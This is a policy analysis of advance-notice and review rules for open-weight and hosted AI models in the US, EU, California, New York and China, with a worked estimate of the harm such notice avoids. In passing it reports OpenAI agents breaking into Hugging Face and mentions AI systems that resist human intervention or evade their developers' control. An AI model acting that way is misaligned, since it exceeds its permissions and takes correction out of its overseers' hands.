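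Progress can also come in large steps. GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2, and its developer, Z.ai, reports that it more than doubled the earlier model's score on ExploitBench. An official who judged the abilities of open-weight models by GLM-5.2 in July would have been badly out of date by the end of August.

The lag also varies between abilities. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to top a major coding leaderboard and beat GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, according to National Law Review. On that measure there was no lag, so no earlier closed launch could have given warning. In UK AISI and CAISI tests on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, The Decoder reports.

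A forecast can't replace a review either. A bank may install its updates faster because of a forecast, but testers still have no weights to examine and no developer to ask for changes. Moonshot gave more specific notice when it presented Kimi K3 on 16 July, 11 days before publishing the weights on 27 July.

### Distillation

Closed launches can also help produce later open-weight models, because other developers can distil a hosted model by training on its saved answers. Withdrawing the hosted model does not reverse this, since the answers and any models trained on them remain.

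The House committees report that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. In testimony to the House China committee, Mahmood described an illicit, state-backed campaign to extract American AI technology, but accepted that Chinese companies have sometimes competed legitimately. The committees and Mahmood both want a tougher policy towards China. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of a model's ability its developer copied and how much it developed independently.

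The committees don't object to distillation itself. They recommend giving American developers of open-weight models "lawful access" to the best American models for training. Uren calls this a possible framework for domestic distillation and expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hate it. If it worked, abilities would pass from closed to open-weight models faster, with the government's approval.

Distillation usually copies less of a model than publishing its weights does. The new model learns only from the answers it receives, so it should learn little about subjects the host refuses to answer questions on. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse than American models at developing exploits. A host also has some chance to interfere with distillation, because it can look for suspicious patterns of requests and close the accounts behind them.

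This leakage narrows the difference between release modes. In the worked example, suppose a distilled model becomes public when the host withdraws the original, and does a quarter as much harm per month for the remaining 10.5 months. The hosted release then causes as much harm as 4.1 months of the original model, and notice that prevents it avoids about 0.10 instead of 0.0375. Notice for open weights still avoids 0.30, about three times as much. The two figures would be equal only if the distilled model were as harmful as the original from the day of withdrawal.

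## United States federal rules and bills

In August 2026, the White House told AI companies that its voluntary review of new models would exclude open-weight models. Yet if advance notice is worth more for open weights, a government with few testers would presumably test those models first. Earlier federal rules and advice had been inconsistent on the issue.

### Rules and advice before 2026

Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, companies had to report to the government when they were training, or intended to train, a very large model. The threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, or 10^23 for models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe the training and how they protected the weights, and share safety test results. The duty began with training, before a company had to choose between offering the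 model through an API and releasing its weights.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed, but never finalized, a rule requiring quarterly reports that would include training runs planned for the next six months. Reports that early would have reached officials in time to discuss filtering the training data. But the reporting threshold was too high to cover the open-weight models of the day. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the amount that would have triggered a report.

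The order also asked for a study of models with widely available weights. NTIA's *Recommendations*, part of the resulting 2024 report, advised against restricting such models for the time being because there was too little evidence about their marginal risk. But it recommended that the government set criteria for which models should be tested before their developers publish the weights. It also recommended audits of some closed models, partly because their abilities indicate what open-weight models will be able to do later.

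NTIA's reason for acting early differs slightly from the worked example's. It argued that restrictions work best before any open-weight model has a capability, because afterwards it may be impossible to remove that capability from circulation. On this view, notice is most useful for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous ability and much less useful for the tenth. NTIA called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it the "policymaking runway". If UK AISI's 2026 estimate of four to seven months for cyber abilities is right, the runway is too short for a government that would have to pass a law before it could act.

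NTIA also said that, if the evidence changed, the government could require a licence before release, allow hosted access but not publication, or make platforms refuse to carry restricted weights. It warned that such measures would burden open-weight developers heavily and depend on other countries taking a similar approach. This was advice, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it on 20 January 2025.

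A week earlier, the Biden administration had issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that would have required licences for model weights for the first time. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. A company could therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, which makes sense on marginal-risk grounds, because a foreign buyer could download something better. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

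An older export rule does require people to notify the government when they publish some encryption source code, but it doesn't apply to model weights. In the 1990s, American companies generally needed a licence to export strong encryption software. From 2000, people could post encryption source code on the internet without a licence if they emailed the web address or a copy of the code to the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA). In March 2021 the department narrowed the duty to code that uses "non-standard" cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved.

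Even a hobbyist can comply with a notice duty like the encryption rule's, which takes one email. But the rule sets no waiting period, so a programmer could post the code and send the email in the same minute. Officials learned where the code was but had no time to examine it before its release. A similar rule for model weights would give a government a list of releases but little chance to affect them.

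### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section deals with new models, and the order's text doesn't mention open weights or hosted access.

Section 3(a) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns cyber abilities only, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below it.

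Because the process is secret, developers can't tell on their own whether a model qualifies. Section 3(b) therefore lets them ask the government about a model they are still developing. They may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", whom developers and officials can choose together. All of this is voluntary under the order.

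The 30-day period ends when the model is released to partners, which may be well before the public release. If GPT-5.6 had followed this timetable, its period would have ended with the preview on 26 June, not the public launch on 9 July. This works well enough for a hosted model because the host can still change it at either point.

The order fits open-weight releases less well. Its review period is counted back from the release to partners, and a developer that publishes weights directly has no such release. A developer that first offers partners hosted access could give the government 30 days before that stage and publish the weights months later. The order provides no second period before publication, so the one irreversible step would have no review of its own. Officials could arrange one with a willing developer, but the order contains no instruction to do so.

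Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. The word "publication" in this disclaimer is the section's closest reference to open weights.

However, that clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls to get Fable 5 taken offline. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' compliance with the order. The kind of pressure OpenAI faced over GPT-5.6 works on any American developer before release, but a shutdown order threatens a developer less once it has published its weights.

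Other parts of the order could help against open-weight models without reviewing them. Section 2 sets up a clearinghouse to find and check software vulnerabilities and distribute fixes. The section also directs agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If a closed model finds a flaw in June and the clearinghouse gets it fixed by September, an open-weight model with the same ability can't be used to exploit that flaw on patched systems in October.

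That depends on the clearinghouse working. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury, which leads the work, had not specifically requested 2027 funding for it. It also warned in July that the voluntary review would have gaps if major developers declined to take part, the review was too short to identify the risks, or the criteria for covered models were narrow, and those criteria became narrower within a month.

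### The framework of August 2026

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, and White House staff presented it to AI companies on 4 August. According to Axios, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The closed-source requirement came from the framework, not the order, which had relied on a test of cyber abilities.

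The evidence for this comes from anonymous sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy. According to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, officials told leading American companies that the exemption also covers Chinese open-weight models.

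These reports agree, but they may share some sources. Axios later reported that the companies had seen and commented on a draft, but that nobody could scan or photograph the final version at the meeting. Accounts of its exact wording therefore depend partly on memory. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The exclusion is well supported, but how it applies to unusual cases is much less certain.

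One such case is a model that starts as a hosted service and later becomes open-weight. While the weights are on the developer's servers, it looks like a closed model. If the framework goes by the developer's plans, the model is exempt from the start, but if it goes by the model's current status, the developer could submit it for review before the hosted stage. It is unclear from the reports which reading applies, although staged release was becoming more common in 2026.

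The framework also reportedly disclaims any intention to restrict open models "once they've been released". Taken literally, this applies only after release, when restrictions on weights are least effective. It leaves open whether the government might ask for something before publication, but the definition of a covered model already excludes open models from the review.

Most of the other reported terms make sense only for a model that will stay secret during the review. Companies would store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who uses it and limit their own employees' access for the 30 days. Officials also asked for models as close as possible to public release. Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what users will get but leaves little time to correct a fault in the training.

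Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, in The Daily Signal. Oh (2026), writing for the Korean news agency Newspim, cites a Wall Street Journal report that developers such as Nvidia would be exempt at first but might be covered later, as their models become more powerful.

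### Why the framework leaves open weights out

Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models are not yet as capable as the best American ones. On this reasoning, they pose less marginal risk, and reviewers should spend their limited time elsewhere. Reports that officials might extend the framework to stronger models fit this explanation.

But the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, and that condition alone would exclude an open-weight model that trails the leaders. The separate requirement that a model be closed matters only if an open-weight model reaches the state of the art. Under the irreversibility argument, notice is most valuable in that case, because no comparable model would already be available to everyone.

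Another explanation is that a voluntary review suits companies that want good relations with the American government, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios. He described the treatment of Chinese models as a separate dispute over access and government purchasing. This explains why the review would achieve little with Moonshot or Alibaba, but not the exemption for Nvidia, an American company whose chief executive regularly talks to the White House.

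The administration also wants American open-weight models to succeed. It values them as dependable and cheaper alternatives to proprietary tools from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report from 24 November in The Straits Times. A White House official told Reuters that strong support for these models was the administration's "clear and long-standing policy".

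National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross made similar remarks at a conference in Las Vegas in August. He also argued that formal regulation would strangle the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. That objection is to mandatory rules, so it can't explain why officials left open-weight models out of a voluntary programme.

Lobbying may have contributed. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the president the week before the framework meeting. Huang had urged the government in a letter to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight tools, and Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz signed it too. Nvidia profits when more companies run such models because it sells them chips. The timing makes Nvidia's influence plausible but doesn't prove it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank,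 told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

Lower capability is the only one of these reasons relevant to how useful advance notice would be. The others concern industrial policy or the limits of a voluntary programme.

### Testing after publication

Despite the exemption, federal testers can examine an open-weight model once it is public, because anyone can download it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done this with Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek V3.1 on 30 September 2025, about six weeks after the weights came out, and evaluated GLM-5.2 in July 2026, the month after its release. Such tests can warn agencies and companies about a model, but they come too late to affect its publication.

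If a developer offers hosted access before releasing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, testers can start earlier as ordinary customers, but they can't test modified copies until the weights are available.

The public may also learn less from later tests. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research, lacked a permanent leader and was informally reporting to a White House office. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. On that budget, the center would struggle to run the worst-case tests that open-weight releases require, whether it received the models before or after release.

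### Changes by early December

On 29 September several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers: controls during training and deployment, internal teams that check those controls, outside auditors, and a board committee that reviews the audits. None of them involves telling the government about a release, and the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

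The accord covers Nvidia and Meta, which have both published open-weight models. Its commitments apply at the company level, so in principle an auditor could examine an open-weight model before publication. But some of the controls involve monitoring for models that enter computer systems in unexpected ways, which a developer can do only while it runs the model itself.

Officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates for these steps, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Neither date depends on when a company releases a model.

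The administration doesn't appear to have extended the August framework to open-weight models. The Reuters report of 24 November still described their exemption as the outcome of the summer's decisions. Reuters also reported that the administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese AI models. Officials would then know where such models run after release, which could help when somebody finds a fault, but they wouldn't learn which model was coming next.

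### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want the government to have more than a voluntary review. Their proposals differ in when the government could act, which largely determines what the government could do about published weights.

| Proposal | When it applies | Treatment of open weights | Power over weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Before a first release, and again after substantial modification | No exemption reported | None over existing copies |
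| Senate draft | Before release | No exemption reported, but only for the most advanced models | None reported |
| House "kill switch" bill | Once officials consider a model risky | No distinction reported | At most over developers and hosts, not private copies |
| China FIREWALL Act | When federal agencies use or buy software | Targets Chinese models | Removes them from government systems |

#### The American AI Security Act

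Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the June order "a step in the right direction" that "lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). On 10 November, he and Republican Mike Lawler of New York introduced the American AI Security Act. According to MeriTalk, the bill would have the Commerce Department write regulations for "covered foundation models". Developers would have to give the NSA access to these models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider range of dangers than the June order covers.

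The NSA would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30. In most cases, the developer could deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. This goes well beyond notice and is close to requiring approval. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

Under that default, if the NSA finished its work a week late, an API host could still carry out the recommendations, but a developer that had published the weights in the meantime could not apply them to existing copies. Reviews of open weights are also more likely to run late because they involve more tests.

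The longer period also has drawbacks. In the worked example, a two-month delay would double the ratio of harm to benefit needed to justify it, to about 6.7 for open weights and 53 for hosted models, unless the extra month helped reviewers find more faults. If defenders got access during the review, their chance of preparing in time would increase from about 18% with 30 days to 31% with 60, using Commey's illustrative rates. The delay would be shorter if the developer submitted the model while still preparing the launch.

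The meaning of "release" matters most when a developer releases a model in stages. The bill reportedly requires a review before the initial release and again before deployment after substantial modifications. Suppose the NSA reviews a hosted model in March and the developer publishes the same weights in September. Because the model would be unchanged, a regulation that followed this wording narrowly might not require another review, even though publication would let users remove safeguards that the NSA had taken into account in March. The Commerce Department could close this gap by treating publication of the weights as a separate release.

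A review requirement is also hard to apply to models modified after publication. If each substantial change to a covered model needed a new review, the NSA could have to review many altered copies from people who had never dealt with the government. If the requirement applied only to the original developer, nobody would have to submit the altered versions, which the experiments with modified models suggest may be the most dangerous.

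The bill would also be hard to enforce against foreign developers. An American company that ignored the NSA would risk penalties, but a company in Beijing could publish its weights without asking the agency. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that Gottheimer announced the bill on 18 September with a second bill about Chinese models.

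#### The China FIREWALL Act

The second bill, formally introduced on 1 October with Republican Nick LaLota of New York, doesn't depend on notice. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. New Jersey 101.5 describes a broader ban on Chinese-developed AI in federal agencies, which would include hosted models.

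The bill regulates use, so it would apply to weights released years ago as easily as to new ones. Agencies would have trouble enforcing its provision on purchased software because models derived from open weights are hard to trace.

#### The Senate draft

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were leading the negotiations. They had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests.

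The draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Whether or not it mentions open weights, the draft would exclude most open-weight models, because they usually trail those companies' best systems. But unlike the August framework, a capability threshold would include an open-weight model that caught up.

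The draft would also need to require developers to give advance notice, or set up an equivalent testing arrangement, to work for open-weight releases. Klobuchar has said that any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, which could meet that need.

Companies could challenge a government block in federal court, and whether the block stays in force during the case would matter more for open weights than for hosted access. Suppose a judge suspends the block and the government wins three months later. A company hosting its model would then have to withdraw it, but if a developer had published weights during those months, the ruling would come too late to prevent copying. If the block stays in force and the company wins, users will have lost three months of access to a model that the government had no right to stop.

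#### The House "kill switch" bill

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bill in July, after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), the bill would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky AI models. In a statement published by his office, Lieu argued that powerful systems can "resist human intervention". He also pointed to the White House's recent actions against models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

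All of those cases involved models running on systems that a company controlled, where a shutdown order can work. The power to issue such orders would give the government a clearer legal basis than the export rules it used against Fable 5. With published weights, an order could reach the developer's download page and, if the power extended to cloud companies, the hosts that run the model, but it could not reach private copies.

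#### Prospects

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. An audit could give officials some idea of what a company was working on, but that isn't the same as notice of a particular release.

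*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is revising the bill, perhaps without Obernolte, to expand the reporting of safety incidents. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they don't give notice of a release.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections. Bills still pending when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, so Gottheimer and the other sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

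## Rules in the European Union, American states, China and the United Kingdom

The European Union has a notice requirement for AI models, which usually takes effect while the developer is still training the model. The US Congress has not passed one, and California and New York rely mainly on reports that developers publish themselves. China vets AI services before the public can use them, and the United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers. None of these systems sets a longer notice period for open-weight models.

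### Notice during training in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of systemic-risk models, its category for the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer.

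The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Because the deadline depends on training, a developer can't delay the notice by delaying the release.

Developers can usually tell before they finish training a model whether it will pass the threshold. According to *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, they have to plan large training runs and reserve the computing power beforehand.

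Meta's Llama 3.1 405B illustrates how early the notice could arrive, although Meta trained it before the duty applied. Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours of training on roughly 16,000 chips, or 80 days if every chip ran throughout. Training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations in total, so the model would have passed the EU threshold on about day 21. A developer that knew this from the start would have to notify the Commission by day 14, and one that noticed only on day 21 would have until day 35. Either way, the Commission would receive notice at least six weeks before this stage of training ended, and the developer would still have to fine-tune and test the model.

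If the two weeks begin when a company reserves its chips, the notice could arrive before training starts, early enough for officials to discuss filtering the training data.

In the notice required by Article 52, the developer has to show that the model meets the threshold and may argue that it nevertheless poses no systemic risk. The developer doesn't have to include test results or say when or how it will release the model. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of the model, but with open weights that might not happen until the model is available to download.

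### The same duty for both release modes

European legislators wrote in recital 112 of the AI Act that early notice is "especially important" for models that developers plan to release as open-source, because compliance with the Act may be harder to ensure after release. This is close to the argument that an open release can't be undone, though it concerns compliance with one law rather than harm in general.

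Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. Article 52 sets the same deadline and requires the same information for hosted and open-weight models. A notice that arrives during training comes well before either kind of release, so open-weight developers may not need an earlier deadline. But officials can't tell from the notice alone which models will become downloadable, so they have to ask the developer, who may not have decided yet.

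Open-source developers get exemptions elsewhere in the Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. To qualify, the licence must let people use, change and share the model, and the weights must be public. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that developers outside the EU don't need to appoint a representative there for such models.

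None of these exemptions covers systemic-risk models. According to *Recital 104* of the EU AI Act, an open-source licence isn't enough to excuse a developer whose model presents systemic risk. A Chinese company that publishes such a model in the EU therefore has to notify the European Commission and appoint a representative, just as an American API host does. The Commission may struggle to enforce this against a company with no offices or paying customers in Europe.

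More open-weight models probably avoid the notice requirement because of the threshold than because of the exemptions. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and that the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Researchers usually estimate training compute as six operations per active weight per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3, a third of the EU threshold. The Commission could designate a model like this, but the developer would have no duty to notify the Commission in advance.

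The duty to notify doesn't cover most altered copies either. According to the European Commission, a person who fine-tunes a model takes on a developer's obligations only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be almost 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, the amount used in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, would take about 7 × 10^20, roughly one 17,000th of the threshold. Someone who removes a published model's safeguards and shares the result therefore doesn't have to notify anyone. The Commission has to consider such copies when the original developer notifies it, because it will probably get no other notice of them.

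### What officials receive before launch

The Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the models and reduce their risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that covers these models. That part specifies which documents companies following the code must give to the AI Office, the branch of the Commission that supervises them.

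| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 notice, required by law | Within two weeks of the developer meeting or foreseeing the threshold | Evidence about the threshold |
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company approving it, which must happen at least two weeks before launch | General procedures, risk levels, and estimates of when a future model will reach the next level |
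| Model report | By launch | Test results, safeguards, and the reasons for judging the risk acceptable |
| Interim report, if the full one is late | Without delay | The reasons for judging the risk acceptable, and any major changes in the wider risks |
| Full report, if late | Up to 15 business days after it was due | Everything in the model report |

The framework describes how a company manages risk across all its models. A company launching its second or third systemic-risk model will normally have one already, so the AI Office may receive nothing new about the model between the Article 52 notice and the launch.

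The model report is far more useful, but the developer can submit it on launch day. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can first submit an interim report, which doesn't have to include test results, and send the full version up to three weeks later. A developer could therefore publish weights three weeks before reporting how an altered copy performs.

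The EU gives its officials a very early warning but no review period. They can use the months after the notice to ask questions, and recital 112 mentions early contact between developers and the AI Office as one of the benefits. A cooperative developer might hand over its results well before launch, but the code doesn't require this. A developer that follows the code can release without waiting for the AI Office to respond.

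The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available in the EU, and the Commission counts both API access and downloads as making it available. If a company opens an API in March and publishes the same weights in June, the model report is due in March, and the June publication doesn't create a new launch deadline.

The code may still require a company to update its report. A company has to do so if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Future of Life Institute's text lists release strategy and the ease of removing safeguards among the sources of risk, and publishing the weights changes both. When a deliberate change to a model prompts the update, the company has to finish the update before making the change available. Whether publication counts as a change to the model is debatable, because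 the weights stay the same. Even if it does, the company has five business days after approving the updated report to give it to the AI Office, so the report could arrive after the weights are public.

Other parts of the code do take release mode into account. Companies must choose safeguards that suit their release plans and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. One suggested safeguard is "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The model report must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities, which is the comparison a reviewer of open weights most needs.

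Under the code, a company's duty to protect weights from theft ends when it publishes them. The duty also doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download. This exemption is based on marginal risk, since stealing such a model would give a thief little that they couldn't get for free.

Mistral signed the code and Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, including Article 52, and must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

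The AI Office may also receive more notices than it can handle. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote in 2025 that they had assumed 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years and called for a safety unit of 100 people. With hundreds of notices, officials would have to decide which models to examine first, and an obvious question would be how each model will be released.

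### What the EU could withdraw or recall

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, including through model recalls. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request that a developer restrict access to, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so in practice the request is close to an order.

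The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, such as a finished chatbot, but not for models. Withdrawing a system means trying to stop anyone from supplying it further. Recalling it means trying to get it back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. Both definitions cover measures "aiming" at these results, so a developer might comply by making a serious effort even if copies remained in use. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments, has the same wording.

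A host could comply with either request. It could block connections from the EU and keep serving the rest of the world. That is easier than checking each user's nationality, which the American order on Fable 5 required. Some Europeans would get around the block by disguising their location, but most business customers probably wouldn't.

After publishing a model's weights, the developer could close its API, tell known customers to stop using the model, and ask hubs to remove copies, as Meta did with LLaMA. A request from the European Commission would give these steps legal force but wouldn't remove private copies.

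Article 93 also applies only to the developer. The Act's definition of a distributor covers companies that supply AI systems, so a site that only stores weights for download doesn't obviously qualify. The Commission would have to find another legal basis to make Hugging Face remove a copy uploaded by someone other than the developer.

The procedure may also take time. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, a law firm's annotated copy of the Act, includes a recital that gives developers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on market surveillance. That law gives companies at least ten working days to respond before the authorities act, unless the matter is urgent. At the download rate gpt-oss-120b later reached, people would download a model about 1.4 million times in those two weeks. The Commission could presumably treat a dangerous open-weight release as urgent, but people would already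 have started downloading the model.

The worked example gives a rough estimate of the remaining benefit. Suppose the Commission gets a faulty open-weight model withdrawn after a month and a half, and this prevents a fifth of the harm in the following ten and a half months, mostly by stopping casual users. The withdrawal would then avoid about 0.105 months of harm, roughly a third of the 0.30 that notice avoids. That is a worthwhile benefit, and it would be larger if European companies dropped the model because of the Commission's decision, even though the request wasn't addressed to them.

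The Commission's Article 93 power to restrict access to a model would be most valuable against open weights if the Commission could use it before publication. Restricting access could include telling a developer not to offer the download at all. However, the Act defines a provider as one that develops a model and places it on the market, so a developer could argue that it isn't yet a provider and that Article 93 doesn't apply. The Commission could answer that Article 52 already imposes duties on "providers" who are still training their models. If the model is already available through an API, the developer can no longer make that argument, and the Commission could ask it not to publish the weights. Staged release therefore gives the Commission a stronger legal position and more time.

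### Reports at the time of release in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. These companies must publish a report on their websites before or when they deploy a new model, with the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part.

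The law defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so the same duty applies to published weights and to an API. A company can post the report and release the model at the same time, as a programmer could under the American rule on encryption code. The state government may therefore learn of the release no earlier than the public does.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. If a developer uses a model internally for six months before publishing the weights, officials could receive one of these summaries before the release. But it would cover dangers such as a model evading its developer's control, and officials would learn little from it about what outsiders could do with the weights.

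SB 53 also requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. This will probably reveal less about open-weight models, because their developers may never learn that a copy was involved in an incident.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, but the ban would still have legally limited the publication of dangerous weights. They would also have had to send their safety plans to state officials before deployment.

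Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced most of that text with language close to California's. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Neither state's law gives officials a fixed period to examine a model before release.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, came closer to addressing the difference between open-weight and API releases. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models completely. Open-source developers objected that nobody could shut down copies on other people's machines, and the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the duty to models and altered versions that the developer still controlled. Developers that hosted their models would still have needed a way to shut them down, but those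 that had published their weights would have needed one only for the copies they ran themselves.

The bill addressed everything outside that control by regulating the decision to release a model. It would have prohibited a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or an altered version of it, would cause or enable critical harm. A developer planning to publish weights would therefore have had to consider how others could alter them. But the bill would have given the state no advance notice of a release, because developers would have had up to 30 days afterward to send the attorney general a statement of compliance.

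Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they operated in high-risk settings. His argument applies to both hosted and open-weight models.

### Filing a service in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to companies that use generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, the internet regulator expects companies to complete this process before they open large chatbots to the public. Chinese officials therefore have something closer to an approval power than their counterparts in the EU or California do.

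Özcan and colleagues note that the measures apply to both open and closed models. But the filing duty depends on offering a service. The measures explicitly include services offered through an API but do not mention downloads, and they exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. A company that only posted weights on a foreign site would therefore have a good argument that it had nothing to file.

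Few important Chinese developers are in that position. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all run their own services, so the regulator will usually know the company and often the model. But it still approves the hosted service, not the weights. A company could in principle have one version of a model approved for its chatbot and publish the weights of another.

Özcan and colleagues describe the measures as mainly concerned with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with unexpected abilities in advanced models. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of ordinary ones. These tests measure refusals, so a model could pass them and still be dangerous once its weights were public.

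The same standard gives the government some influence over models published by companies that run no service. It directs anyone who builds a public service on another company's model to use one already on file. A developer that wants Chinese businesses to adopt its weights therefore has a commercial reason to file the model, even without a legal duty.

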